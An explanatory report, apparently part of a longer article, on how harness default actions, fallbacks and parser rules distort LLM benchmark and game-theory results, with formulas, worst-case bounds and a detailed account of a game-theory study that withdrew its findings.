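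For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also gives the number of tasks that involved a fallback. The last column below shows the success rate for the tasks Fable completed alone, calculated using that number.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback answers | Score with fallbacks as failures | Success on tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
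| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, a customer can expect a score of about 22.9 percent with the fallback switched on and about 10.7 percent without it. The 41.8 percent score covers only the quarter of tasks that did not trigger a fallback. Those tasks may be unusually easy or hard, so the score doesn't show how Fable would have done on the rest.

Substitution therefore produces a higher score than counting refusals as failures, but the score can still be lower than the blocked model could have achieved. Claude Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without its public safeguards. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' own documents, Mythos scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable scored 84.3, while on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, they scored 80.3 and 80.0. Vals AI saw many refusals on Terminal-Bench, so substitution by a weaker model probably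 explains at least part of the gap there.

Published fallback rates are hard to compare because they use different units. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, found fallbacks in about 8 percent of its tasks for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output tokens. A task can involve a fallback for only a small part of its text, so these figures don't show that fallbacks became half as common.

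A fallback is also a retry rule that applies only to some models. If a leaderboard reruns Fable's refusals on Opus but scores another company's refusals as failures, Fable gets an extra attempt. This is reasonable when comparing products, because the customer gets the extra attempt too, but when comparing models it is the kind of special treatment that Ye and colleagues designed their harness to exclude.

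### Unfinished work, prompts to continue and prescribed answers

Sometimes the model and the harness both contribute to the recorded action, which makes it less clear whether to call that action a default.

An agent may reach its step or cost limit before it has finished. SWE-bench (2025), which tests models on repairing real software, published agent code that ends the run at either limit but lets the agent recover from a badly formatted reply. When a run reaches a limit, some software-repair harnesses submit for grading whatever changes the agent has made. If those changes pass the tests, they can reasonably count as evidence of the model's ability, because the model wrote them. But a researcher studying whether agents know when their work is finished should treat the submission as a default action, because the harness made it and the model never judged the work complete.

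A message telling the model to continue influences its next decision but still leaves that decision to the model. In Inspect's standard agent, the model is supposed to act by calling tools and finish by calling one named "submit". If it replies without calling any tool, the harness sends a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." UK AISI says the missing call is typically an oversight. But the model may also have stopped deliberately, to refuse or to ask the user a question, and the message then pushes it to continue, as happened in the CAPTCHA case that Li and colleagues described.

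The researcher can change this behaviour by switching off the "submit" tool. By default, the agent then ends the run at the first reply that calls no tool. A reply such as "Should I delete the old files?" would therefore end the run with the tool off but lead to further action with it on. A study that reports how often an agent stops to ask for permission needs to state which setting it used.

A prompt may instruct the model to write "I do not know" if it can't find an answer. When the model follows that instruction, the recorded answer appears in its raw output, so it is the model's action even though the researcher chose the words. If the harness enters the same sentence after an empty reply, it is a default action. The two look identical in a results file, so a reader could mistake a series of server errors for the model admitting that it doesn't know the answers.

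## How much default actions can move a result

When a model's decisions do not affect one another, default actions can distort a measured rate only up to a limit, which anyone can calculate from the share of actions that were defaults. Repeated games have no such limit, because the other player responds to the default action and the model then responds to that player.

### Separate decisions

Suppose a model faces *N* separate decisions and a researcher counts how often it cooperates. Let *f* be the default share and *m* the valid-only rate. Let *d* be 1 if the default action is "cooperate" and 0 if it is "defect". The model made (1 − *f*)*N* of the decisions and cooperated in a share *m* of them. The harness made the other *fN*, and each of those adds *d* to the count. Adding the two parts and dividing by *N* gives the as-recorded rate:

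*r* = (1 − *f*)*m* + *fd*

Subtracting *m* gives the distortion:

*r* − *m* = *f*(*d* − *m*)

The same formula works for any behaviour, with *d* equal to 1 if the default action shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If the default picks at random between two moves, *d* averages 0.5.

The distortion depends on how often the model fails and how far the default is from the model's usual behaviour. If the harness enters "defect" for 10 percent of decisions, the measured cooperation rate falls by 9 percentage points for a model that otherwise cooperates 90 percent of the time, but by only 1 point for a model that otherwise cooperates 10 percent of the time. The distortion can never exceed the share of decisions filled by the default, because the default's cooperation rate and the model's both lie between 0 and 1.

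The formula fits published data from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, in which the harness entered "defect" for empty replies. In rounds 1 and 2, 1,518 of 1,600 replies contained text, and the models cooperated in 94.5 percent of those. The default share was therefore 5.1 percent, and the formula gives an as-recorded rate of 89.7 percent, the same as in the data. By rounds 9 and 10, only 1,361 of 1,600 replies contained text. The valid-only rate was 89.4 percent and the as-recorded rate was 76.1 percent, which matches the formula to within rounding.

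Recorded cooperation fell by 13.6 points between those rounds, but by only 5.1 points among replies with text. Most of the apparent drop came from a rise in the share of default actions, from 5.1 to 14.9 percent.

### False rankings and false effects

Suppose model A cooperates in 90 percent of the decisions it makes itself and model B in 80 percent. B always answers, but A fails to answer 20 percent of the time, and the harness then records "defect". A's recorded cooperation rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, so B appears more cooperative.

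The order reverses once A's default share, *f*, passes 1/9, or about 11 percent, because 0.9 × (1 − *f*) then falls below 0.8. A smaller share is enough when the models' cooperation rates are closer. If B cooperated in 88 percent of its decisions, a default share of just over 2 percent would put A behind.

A default of "cooperate" would instead raise A to 92 percent and widen its lead. B could then overtake A only if B failed more than half the time, because each failure adds little to a rate that is already 80 percent. The choice of default can therefore decide which model comes first, even when neither model's behavior changes.

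Default actions can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose a model cooperates in 90 percent of its own decisions under both a short prompt and a long one, but fails to answer on 5 percent of decisions with the short prompt and 30 percent with the long one. If the default is "defect", the as-recorded cooperation rates are 85.5 and 63 percent. A researcher would conclude that the long prompt makes the model much less cooperative, although it only makes the model answer less often. If the default were "cooperate", the rates would be 90.5 and 93 percent, and the long prompt would seem to make the model slightly more cooperative.

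A significance test would not reveal that the 22.5-point gap is false. With 1,000 decisions under each prompt, the gap is about 12 times its standard error, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, such as missing answers. These remain however large the sample is, because some of the new answers will be missing too.

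Equal default shares remove this kind of false effect, but the defaults still shrink real effects. If two conditions have the same *f* and *d*, the difference between their as-recorded rates is (1 − *f*) times the difference between their valid-only rates. A relative change can shrink more, because the default moves the two rates by different amounts.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, filled in missing answers during analysis. It compared a failure rate under two conditions, then repeated the comparison with missing answers counted as failures. The higher rate rose by 6 points, from 64.5 to 70.6 percent, and the lower one by 16 points, from 18.9 to 34.9 percent. These increases imply that roughly 17 and 20 percent of answers were missing, respectively, so the lower rate rose more mainly because it started lower. The average reduction between the conditions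 shrank from 72.9 to 55.5 percent.

### What the model would have done

A valid-only rate removes the harness's choices, but it describes only the decisions the model answered. Let *u* be the rate at which the model would have cooperated on the decisions it missed. If it had answered everything, its overall rate would have been

(1 − *f*)*m* + *fu*

The valid-only rate equals this only if *u* = *m*, meaning the model would have behaved the same way on the decisions it missed as on those it answered.

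Economists and statisticians often make this assumption, which they call *missing at random*. Manski argues that it is rarely credible except in an ideal randomised experiment, where chance alone determines which outcomes go unobserved.

The assumption is doubtful for language models too. A model might cooperate after a few sentences of reasoning but deliberate at length whenever it considers defecting. It would then run out of tokens mostly on turns when it was about to defect, and the valid-only rate would make it look more cooperative than it is. The rate would understate cooperation for a model that deliberated longest before forgiving an opponent.

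*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* simulates non-random gaps by hiding some of the incorrect answers. For example, if a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and half of its 30 wrong answers are missing, its accuracy on the remaining 85 is 82 percent, which is 12 points too high.

Analysts can correct for missing answers when the gaps depend on something they observed. *MIRROR* found that missing answers were associated with features such as the model, the subject and the difficulty of the question, and then gave more weight to observed answers that resembled the missing ones. The estimated reduction stayed at 72.9 percent, which suggests only that gaps related to the included features did not distort the estimate. When the analysis allowed the gaps to depend moderately on the missing answers themselves, the reduction could be anywhere from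 12.3 to 77.8 percent.

### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the missing decisions, *u* can be anything from 0 to 1. Substituting those two values gives the lowest and highest possible rates:

(1 − *f*)*m* ≤ rate if the model had answered everything ≤ (1 − *f*)*m* + *f*

Model A's cooperation rate therefore lies between 72 and 92 percent. The interval is 20 points wide because A missed 20 percent of its decisions. The lower end is the rate recorded with a "defect" default, and the upper end is the rate recorded with a "cooperate" default. Recording a fixed default amounts to assuming that the model would have made that choice every time it missed a decision.

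Model B's 80 percent lies inside A's interval, so the data alone cannot show which model is more cooperative. A is more cooperative if it would have cooperated in more than 40 percent of the decisions it missed. That seems likely, since A cooperated in 90 percent of the others, but it is an assumption.

When two rates are compared, the range of possible differences is as wide as their two ranges combined. The possible cooperation rates are 85.5 to 90.5 percent with the short prompt above and 63 to 93 percent with the long one, so the long prompt may have lowered cooperation by as much as 27.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7.5. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that worst-case bounds on a causal effect often include zero, which can make them seem uninteresting in practice.

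The method also works for scores with more than two values. For ratings from 1 to *M*, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives an interval of width (*M* − 1)*f* for the average. On a scale from 1 to 7, missing 10 percent of the answers gives an interval 0.6 points wide. The paper also proves that nobody can narrow the interval without further information or assumptions.

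Statisticians were slow to adopt the idea. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a related calculation for surveys with missing responses in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski revived the approach in 1989. In his view, a wide interval honestly describes what can be learned from the data, and a precise estimate gets its precision from assumptions that may be wrong.

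The usefulness of the bounds depends mainly on how many answers are missing. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition, one of a GPT model's 500 responses was missing for one task, so its possible accuracy was 51.4 to 51.6 percent. The bounds cover only technical failures. A response in an invalid form counts as incorrect in both bounds, which makes sense in a test with right answers. In the prisoner's dilemma neither move is an error, so an unreadable reply can't simply count as either move.

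The result is much less clear in *AMEL*, where about 7 percent of replies were unparsable. Earlier messages shifted a model's judgements by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. Replacing every unparsable reply with the answer that most weakened this effect reduced it to 0.025, and using the answer that most strengthened it raised it to 0.32. *AMEL* considers values near the original estimate more realistic, because the effect would fall to 0.025 only if the missing answers all went against it. However, an effect that small would be indistinguishable from zero, since the study estimates its effective sample at only about 870 observations.

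Researchers can also use the bounds to test whether a result is robust to missing data. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models revise probability estimates, replaces each missing value with the one least favourable to its conclusion and recalculates the uncertainty interval. The result counts as robust only if the new interval still supports that conclusion.

Manski describes assumptions that are weaker than assuming the gaps are random but can still narrow the bounds. In his example, the records of three clinicians give intervals of 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent for patients' chance of survival. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 50 and 60 percent. An evaluator could run a model at several token limits and combine the intervals in the same way. This would require assuming that the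 limit affects whether the model finishes its reply but not which move it would choose.

### One default in a repeated game

All of these calculations require the decisions to be separate. Manski states a similar condition in his analysis of medical treatment, that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. Players who respond to each other violate this condition.

Suppose two players, X and Y, both play tit-for-tat for 10 rounds. Without interference, they would cooperate in every round. In round 3, X returns an empty reply and the harness enters "defect" for X. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the asterisk marks the default action.

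| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| Y | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |

In round 4, Y copies the defection, while X copies Y's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round until the game ends. The harness supplied one of the 20 decisions, so the default share is 5 percent, but cooperation falls from 100 to 60 percent.

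Masking the default action barely helps. Of the 19 decisions left, 12 are cooperative, so the valid-only cooperation rate is 63 percent. X and Y chose the seven remaining defections themselves, and a perfect provenance label would attribute those defections to them, but none would have happened without the harness's move.

X, the player that failed to answer, even looks better than Y. X cooperated in six of the nine decisions it made itself (67 percent), and Y in six of ten (60 percent). Y never failed to answer, so a table of default shares by model would give no reason to doubt its result. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that default actions also distorted the ratings of the failing models' opponents.

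The worst-case bounds for separate decisions fail here too. For this game, they would put cooperation between 12 and 13 decisions out of 20, or 60 to 65 percent. But if X had answered and cooperated in round 3, the figure would have been 100 percent, so one missing answer leaves an uncertainty of 40 points instead of 5.

An early default does more damage than a late one. In a game of *T* rounds between these players, a single default defection in round *t* causes *T* − *t* further defections, and the as-recorded cooperation rate is

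1 − (*T* − *t* + 1) / 2*T*

A single default action leaves cooperation at 95 percent if it comes in the last of ten rounds, but reduces it to 50 percent if it comes in the first. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a default in the first round would cause the same reduction, although the default share would be only 0.05 percent.

### How the players respond

Tit-for-tat is unusually bad at recovering from mistakes. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that when two tit-for-tat players take turns, they can return to cooperation only through another mistake. Some other strategies forgive more easily, and some never forgive. The table shows, for each strategy, what the same default defection in round 3 does when both players follow it.

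| Strategy of both players | As-recorded cooperation | Valid-only cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 95% | 100% |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 95% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, but forgive one defection in three at random | 86% on average | 90% on average |
| Tit-for-tat | 60% | 63% |
| Grim: never forgive a defection | 30% | 32% |

The default share is 5 percent in every row. Without the default, cooperation would have been 100 percent in every row.

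Several default actions in the same game can be worse than random errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* considers tit-for-tat players who occasionally make the opposite move by mistake. Over a long game, their average payoff approaches that of players who choose at random. With the payoffs used here, that is 2.25 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. But these mistakes can go in either direction, so an accidental cooperation sometimes repairs the damage.

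A "defect" default can never do that. It changes nothing when it replaces a defection, and when it replaces the cooperative half of an alternating pattern, both players defect in that round and then copy each other's defection until the game ends. If failures keep occurring at random, a long enough game between these players will therefore end in permanent mutual defection, at 1 point per round. With "cooperate" as the default, occasional failures would instead lead the same players to permanent cooperation and hide any tendency to retaliate.

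The encyclopedia also discusses players who know when they have made a mistake and can make up for it by cooperating more in later rounds. A model can't do this if the harness doesn't tell it that the defection was a default.

Language models don't follow such simple rules, but they can fall into the same pattern. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, two copies of Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds while the harness randomly reversed 10 percent of their moves. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step with each other. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected for the rest of the game. The model chose the first defection itself, and later random reversals may have contributed, so this game can't show what a single default would do.

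Across the study's games, agents told only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of 0.09 when they couldn't exchange messages and 0.22 when they could. If those probabilities stayed constant, an agent would take about 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and between 4 and 5 with them. An early default could therefore affect most of a ten-round game. These figures come from one fairly small model, and stronger models may recover faster or more slowly.

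*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested how an agent responds when its opponent is made to defect, in a game where profits depend on the amount each player chooses. In round 6, the experimenters set the opponent's choice to an aggressive 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. In round 7, they lowered the opponent's choice to 2.5, and the agent returned to a cooperative 3.75. The damage was temporary, but cooperation resumed after the experimenters imposed a concession that a harness entering default actions would not normally supply.

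*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* proposes a way to measure how much interaction magnifies a small change. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares how far a change in the prompt moves the cooperation rate when a model plays another model (*S*ᴸᴸᴹ) and when it plays fixed programs (*S*ᶠⁱˣᵉᵈ). The measure is the difference,

*A* = *S*ᴸᴸᴹ − *S*ᶠⁱˣᵉᵈ

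and a positive value means that play between models amplifies the change. An evaluator could insert a default action instead of changing the prompt. One of the four fixed programs is tit-for-tat, however, which itself returns defections. A value near zero would therefore not prove that default actions have no lasting effect.

### Whole episodes

In a repeated game, the number of episodes that contain a default action can matter more than the number of default actions. For example, if 100 ten-round games between tit-for-tat players include 20 "defect" defaults among their 2,000 decisions, the default share is 1 percent. If 20 of the games each have one default in round 3, cooperation in those games falls to 60 percent, and the overall rate falls from 100 to 92 percent. If all 20 defaults occur in a single game, that game has no cooperation, but the overall rate falls only to 99 percent.

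If each decision fails independently with probability *f*, the chance that an episode of *n* decisions contains at least one default action is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of actions are defaults and they occur independently, 33 percent of episodes would be expected to contain at least one default in a ten-round game between two models, and 70 percent in a 30-round game. Real failures tend to cluster, which usually means that fewer episodes are affected. The only way to know how many are affected is to count them and note the round in which each episode's first default occurred.

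Decisions made before anyone could react to a default action are still valid data. In the tit-for-tat game, X and Y made five such decisions, including Y's move in round 3, and cooperated in all of them. An analysis limited to these decisions would give the correct rate of 100 percent here. In other games it could be misleading, because it would give extra weight to the early rounds, when players have had little reason to retaliate. Leaving out affected episodes would avoid that problem, but it could favour easy episodes, just as ending an episode at the first failure does.

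## A game-theory study that withdrew its findings

Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported that seven language models bluffed, cooperated and bid in distinctive ways. When they later checked those results against the raw transcripts, they found that many of the moves were default actions supplied by the harness. Their correction withdraws several of the main findings and gives many figures both with and without the default actions, so readers can see how a parser's rule was mistaken for a model's strategy.

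### Four games and an auction

The study was meant to measure *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know or intend and to act on it. The models played 1,855 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each of the first four games below targets a different part of that ability. The auction was a control, because a good bid does not depend on what the opponent knows or intends.

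| Game | Rounds | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Dixit | 4 | One gives a clue to one of six scenes and predicts how confident the other will be in its guess |
| Strategic Claim | 10 | Each makes a claim about a private number and may bluff |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 15 | Each sends a message, then cooperates or defects |
| Say the Same Thing | Up to 20 | Both choose a word at the same time, until the words match |
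| Sealed-bid auction | 10 | Each bids for an item whose value only it knows |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the model that most often used up the study's 1,024-token limit before answering. Kimi's documentation now advises a limit of at least 16,000 tokens for its thinking models.

### Defection by default

In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 faced 1,920 decisions, and 1,498 of them (78 percent) were default defections.

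Empty replies became more frequent as the game went on, from 82 in the first two rounds to 239 in rounds 9 and 10. These published counts combine all seven models, but the total for this game was 1,517, so nearly all came from Kimi K2. Kimi K2 made 256 decisions in each pair of rounds, so the harness chose for it less than a third of the time in the first two rounds and about nine times in ten in rounds 9 and 10.

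Kimi K2's recorded cooperation therefore fell from 77 percent to 5 percent over the 15 rounds. In their first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun interpreted this decline as "strategic defection timing". They supported this with a *quantal response* model, in which a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ*U*), where *U* is the action's expected payoff. A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large λ almost always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. They estimated λ at 1.10 for Kimi K2 and about zero for every other model.

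Defection pays more in any single round, so a player that defects nearly every time appears intent on maximising its payoff. The estimate of 1.10 therefore reflected the parser's rule, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun have retracted it. They had also suggested that sustained cooperation might require the step-by-step reasoning that set Kimi K2 apart, although Kimi K2 had the steepest recorded fall in cooperation. The reasoning made Kimi K2's results different by using up its tokens.

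Default defections also lowered the average for the whole group. In the first release, cooperation settled near 70 percent. In the corrected data, the recorded rate ends at 76 percent, but the rate among replies that contained text stays between 89 and 95 percent through all 15 rounds.

Even the higher figures should be interpreted with care. Kimi K2 had almost stopped answering by the last five rounds, so the rate for those rounds mostly reflects the other six models. Some of their defections may also have been retaliation for a default action supplied by the harness.

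### Honesty by default

In Strategic Claim, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges the opponent if the opponent's claim reaches it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. If a player catches a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the accusation is false, the challenger loses 2 points and the accused player gains 2.

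When a model returned an empty reply, the harness entered a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5. It did this in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 decisions and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280. A claim of 1 can never be a bluff, so every default counted as honest play.

The first release reported that players holding a 1, 2 or 3 bluffed 52 percent of the time in the first two rounds and 35 percent in rounds 9 and 10. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated a theoretical optimum of 34 percent and concluded that the models were converging on it. The corrected rates, which exclude the empty replies, are quite different.

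| Rounds | Bluff rate as recorded | Bluff rate among replies with text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42.9% | 56.5% |
| 3–4 | 45.1% | 63.8% |
| 5–6 | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| 7–8 | 33.0% | 48.3% |
| 9–10 | 34.4% | 51.5% |

The models that answered were still bluffing about half the time at the end. The recorded bluffing rate was close to 34 percent because defaults made up a third of the decisions by then, up from a quarter at the start.

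The problem was visible in the data, where 25.9 percent of all rows contained a claim below the player's own number. The rules forbade such claims, but the game software did not enforce this. Nearly all of these claims were defaults. The original analysis dropped these rows when it fitted models of behaviour, which left 175 decisions for Kimi K2. Most of those presumably came from rounds in which its number was 1, which made the default claim legal. None of the 175 was a bluff, and the first release placed Kimi K2 among the models that played close to the theoretical optimum.

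### A default that bids perfectly

In the auction, each player's value for the item is a random number from 0 to 100. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the opponent always bids half its value, a bid of *b* (up to 50) wins with probability *b*/50, so a player with value *v* can expect a profit of

(*v* − *b*) × *b*/50

This is largest at *b* = *v*/2, so bidding half one's value is the best reply to an opponent who does the same, which makes it the game's equilibrium.

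When a model's auction reply was unusable, the harness entered a default bid of half the bidder's value, which was also the optimal bid. 88.8 percent of Kimi K2's auction replies were unusable and were therefore recorded as optimal bids. A default of zero would have made the problem easier to notice.

A separate rule affected models that did answer. If the parser could not find a reply in the requested format, it took the first number in the text as the bid. A reply such as "My value is 80, so I will bid 40" would have become a bid of 80. This rule overwrote between 1 and 11 percent of the bids from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

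These errors weaken an argument that used the auction as a control. In the first release, auction ratings had almost no correlation with ratings in the other games (0.09 to 0.14), which suggested that those games measured something beyond general strategic skill. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could not reproduce these correlations. The recorded data give 0.36, −0.41 and 0.34, and the parser supplied so many of the bids that the auction can no longer support the argument.

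Say the Same Thing had both a parser problem and a design flaw. Parser artefacts made up 35.7 percent of its recorded moves, and in 62 games the two players supposedly converged on the word "word". The scoring also gave both players the same points in every game, so each game counted as a draw and every model's rating stayed at exactly 1,500, however the models played. The first release nevertheless took the identical ratings as evidence that current models find the task trivial. The task does turn out to be very easy, since the players matched in 99.6 percent of the 264 games in which every move was readable.

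### The validity rule

Pechon-Elkins and Chun used their validity mask to calculate each model's share of valid moves in each game, and excluded a model from a game's ratings if its share was below 50 percent.

The table lists the ratings from the first release beside these shares. The average rating is about 1,500, and a higher rating means a model won more or beat stronger opponents.

| Model | Text-Dixit rating (valid moves) | Strategic Claim rating (valid moves) | Prisoner's dilemma rating (valid moves) |
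|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1681 (14.0%) | 1187 (0.5%) | 1886 (21.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 1634 (76.4%) | 1258 (14.0%) | 1566 (99.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1581 (35.3%) | 1499 (80.5%) | 1415 (77.4%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1463 (100%) | 1571 (100%) | 1323 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1406 (100%) | 1680 (100%) | 1436 (100%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1386 (100%) | 1651 (100%) | 1320 (100%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1333 (100%) | 1687 (99.9%) | 1442 (100%) |

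The cut-off removes Kimi K2 from all three games, GPT-5-mini from Strategic Claim and Gemini 2.5 from Text-Dixit. No share lies between 35.3 and 76.4 percent, so any cut-off between those values would have removed the same entries.

A cut-off of 90 percent would have removed three more. There is a case for it, because a rating depends on who won the whole game, and nobody can subtract the effect of a single default move from that result. Gemini 2.5 kept its rating in the prisoner's dilemma with 77.4 percent valid moves. If its invalid moves had occurred independently, only about 2 percent of its 15-round games would have had none. Clustering probably makes the true figure higher, but many of the games behind the rating must still contain moves the model did not choose.

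The round-by-round rates of bluffing and cooperation use a looser rule that keeps every reply containing any text, so they can include truncated replies that the mask would reject.

### Rated against the harness

Default actions also affected the ratings of models that always answered. The first release used Elo ratings, the system best known from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. As *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) explains, these ratings are usually interpreted as estimates from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player one fixed strength. On the Elo scale, the chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

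1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400))

where *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are their ratings. Kimi K2 had no single strength in this sense, because a different mixture of model and harness was playing from round to round. Its opponents still gained or lost rating points against that mixture.

In Strategic Claim, the habits that earned those points can be worked out from the rules. The harness always claimed 1 and challenged every claim of 5 or 6 but no lower claim, so bluffs up to 4 carried no risk. Against these defaults, a model that always claims its true number and never challenges a claim of 1 will average 3.3 points a round, while the harness averages −0.5. A model that claims 6 every time will average 0 points to the harness's 3. A model could thus gain or lose rating points depending on whether its habits suited one fixed rule, which two of its six possible opponents mostly followed. When those two played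 each other, the harness chose most of the moves on both sides.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects never scores less than its opponent. Once the harness was defecting by default on Kimi K2's behalf, Kimi K2 could no longer fall behind, and it finished with the highest rating in the game by 320 points. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5 percent of the time and had the lowest rating. It lost 5 to 0 in every round where it cooperated and Kimi K2 gave no response. The rating was intended to measure how well a model handles relationships, but these losses lowered GPT-4o-mini's rating for cooperating with an opponent that had not chosen a move.

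For the correction, Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the game-by-game updates with a single Bradley–Terry fit to all the games. With every recorded game included, the ratings of the seven models in Strategic Claim span 626 points, which would give the top model a 97 percent chance of beating the bottom one. The valid ratings span 136 points, which gives the top model a 69 percent chance.

The 626-point and 136-point spreads are not directly comparable, because the second includes only five models. In the recorded ratings, those five spanned 190 points. Most of the fall from 626 to 136 therefore comes from removing Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, whose low ratings were largely due to the harness. The drop from 190 to 136 better indicates how much the defaults distorted the other five models' ratings.

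The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), excludes unplayed games, including forfeits, from its ratings. But a game normally counts once both players have made a move, so the same rule would have included many games in which Kimi K2 answered in round 1 and later stopped responding.

### A trade-off between skills

The first release claimed that models good at taking another's perspective were bad at bluffing. Ratings in Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim had a correlation of −0.95, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

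The ratings table suggests another explanation. Kimi K2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 had the three highest ratings in Text-Dixit and the three lowest in Strategic Claim. They were also the only models with a substantial number of invalid moves in Text-Dixit. If the default actions happened to do well in one game and badly in the other, they would produce a strong negative correlation without any trade-off between skills.

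To check whether a single unusual model produced the correlation, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had recalculated it seven times, leaving out a different model each time. It stayed between −0.93 and −0.99. This check can detect the effect of one outlier, but three models had the same problem, so at least two of them remained in every recalculation.

With the improved ratings, the correlation in the recorded data is −0.81. Only four models have enough valid moves in both games, and for them the correlation is −0.36, with a 95 percent interval from −0.96 to 0.85. That interval is compatible with nearly any relationship, so the data can't establish a trade-off or rule one out. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so the smallest possible *p*-value from the permutation test is 2/24, or about 0.083, and even a perfect correlation would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

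### Errors unrelated to the parser

Some of the mistakes would have remained if every model had answered every time. The theoretical bluff rate of 34 percent came from a simplified version of Strategic Claim with different payoffs. In the game the models actually played, a challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. If *p* is the probability that a claim is a bluff, challenging neither gains nor loses on average when

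4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 0

which gives *p* = 1/3. An exact solution of the game has players always bluff when they hold a 1 or a 2, and claim honestly otherwise. They therefore bluff in two-thirds of the cases where they hold a 1, 2 or 3, and in one-third of all cases. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had measured the first of these rates, for which the right target was 67 percent. The defaults brought the recorded rate down to 34.4 percent, almost exactly the wrong target, and the two errors together looked like a confirmed prediction.

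The description of the prisoner's dilemma was also wrong. According to the first release, the number of rounds varied and the players knew that it could not exceed 15. Players who know the last possible round have a theoretical reason to defect throughout, because nobody can punish a defection in that round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. Every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompts contained no information about the length, so sustained cooperation is less surprising than it first appeared.

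A bug in the analysis code had a larger effect. In a side experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku played Strategic Claim with the usual prompt, a formal rewording and a bare list of payoffs. The first release reported that both alternatives cut bluffing to exactly zero, and concluded that a game-like story triggers strategic behaviour. The bug produced those zeros. Claude Haiku's bluff rate stayed near 59 percent under all three prompts, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8 percent with the usual prompt to between 65 and 67 percent with the other two.

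This last error resembles a default action, since software recorded a fixed value in place of a model's behaviour. But the transcripts contained the models' actual moves, so a corrected script could recover the true rates. The transcripts contain no such moves for Kimi K2's empty replies.

### Open questions after the correction

Some findings still hold for the models that answered. Their bluff rates in Strategic Claim range from 10.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 73.2 percent for Claude Haiku, a difference far too large for the remaining errors to explain. But assuming that each language model bluffs at one fixed rate predicts its choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 (88 percent) than with a 1 (50 percent), although the exact solution requires it never to bluff with a 3. The study therefore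 offers little evidence that strategic calculation explains the differences in bluff rates.

The results for Gemini 2.5 are less reliable. Many of its replies broke off mid-reasoning, and the parser extracted a move from the unfinished text. Such a move passes the validity test because it appears in the raw output, but the complete reply might have ended with a different one.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose a different weakness in the corrected λ estimates for Strategic Claim. The estimates still use the payoff formula from the first release, so they measure how models respond to payoffs that the game did not offer.

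Part of the original error also remains unexplained. The bluff rates in the first release, which fell from 52 to 35 percent, do not match the transcripts, whether the defaults are included or removed. The transcripts and validity labels are public, but the code for the correction is due with a later release. The experiment can no longer be repeated in full because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o-mini.

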